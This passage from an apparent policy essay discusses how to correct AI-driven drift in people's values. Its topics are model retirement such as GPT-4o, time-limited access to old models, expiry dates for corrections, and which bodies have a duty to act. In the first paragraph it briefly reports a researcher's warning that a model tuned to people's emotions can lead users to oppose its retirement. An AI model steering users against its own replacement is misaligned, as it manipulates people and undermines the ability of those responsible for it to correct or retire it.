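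It is dangerous to rely on the argument that users' attachment to a model is itself part of the problem, because a company could use it to dismiss every complaint about the model's retirement. The argument may be true of some users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But someone who built a business around GPT-4o had an ordinary reason to object, and even a person with an unhealthy attachment may be right that two weeks' notice was too short.

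Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. If the old model had a harmful slant, open-ended access would leave the people it had influenced most with the uncorrected version. Access for a fixed period, perhaps three months, is a reasonable compromise. Some users will find a way round any withdrawal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes people recreating GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it remained available to developers. A correction can succeed for the population even if a few people avoid it.

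### Corrections that outlive their purpose

A correction can also block a change that people would later have welcomed. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, AI assistants held people back when conditions changed, and a rule that fixed the balance between career and family at its 2026 level could do the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work.

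Every correction should have an expiry date. After two years, say, it would lapse unless the responsible body renewed it on the basis of new surveys and a new panel. If values have not moved back by then, either the correction is too weak or AI was not the main cause, and the body should change the correction or drop it. However, a useful correction may lapse because nobody is paying attention or a company lobbies hard. Scheduling the surveys and the panel in advance makes this less likely.

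### Who could act, and who has to

| Who | What they could do | Whether they have a duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Change the assistant, keep old versions, test remedies on some users | To avoid manipulation and some specific harms, but not to correct drift |
| Regulators | Investigate, demand records, fine companies that break the rules above | Only within those rules |
| Schools, employers and health services | Organise pauses and practice, keep human advice available | General duties to pupils, staff and patients, none specific to drift |
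| Parliaments | Create a duty to measure and respond | None |

Only companies can change an assistant directly. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework of Gandhi and colleagues to judge what companies that deploy AI agents contribute to a society's ability to cope. It also notes the objection that the word "resilience" can shift responsibility onto the people who have to adjust. The same could happen with drift if schools and families were left to organise pauses while the companies' assistants kept the slant.

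None of the rules described here requires anyone to correct a gradual, unintended change in values, even if surveys have found it, experiments have traced it to AI, and a panel has rejected it. A parliament could close this gap without deciding which values are right, by giving a named regulator the duty to respond to such a finding and the power to order a narrow, temporary change to an assistant. Until a parliament does this, correction will depend on whether a company chooses to act, even though its users may rate the corrected assistant lower.
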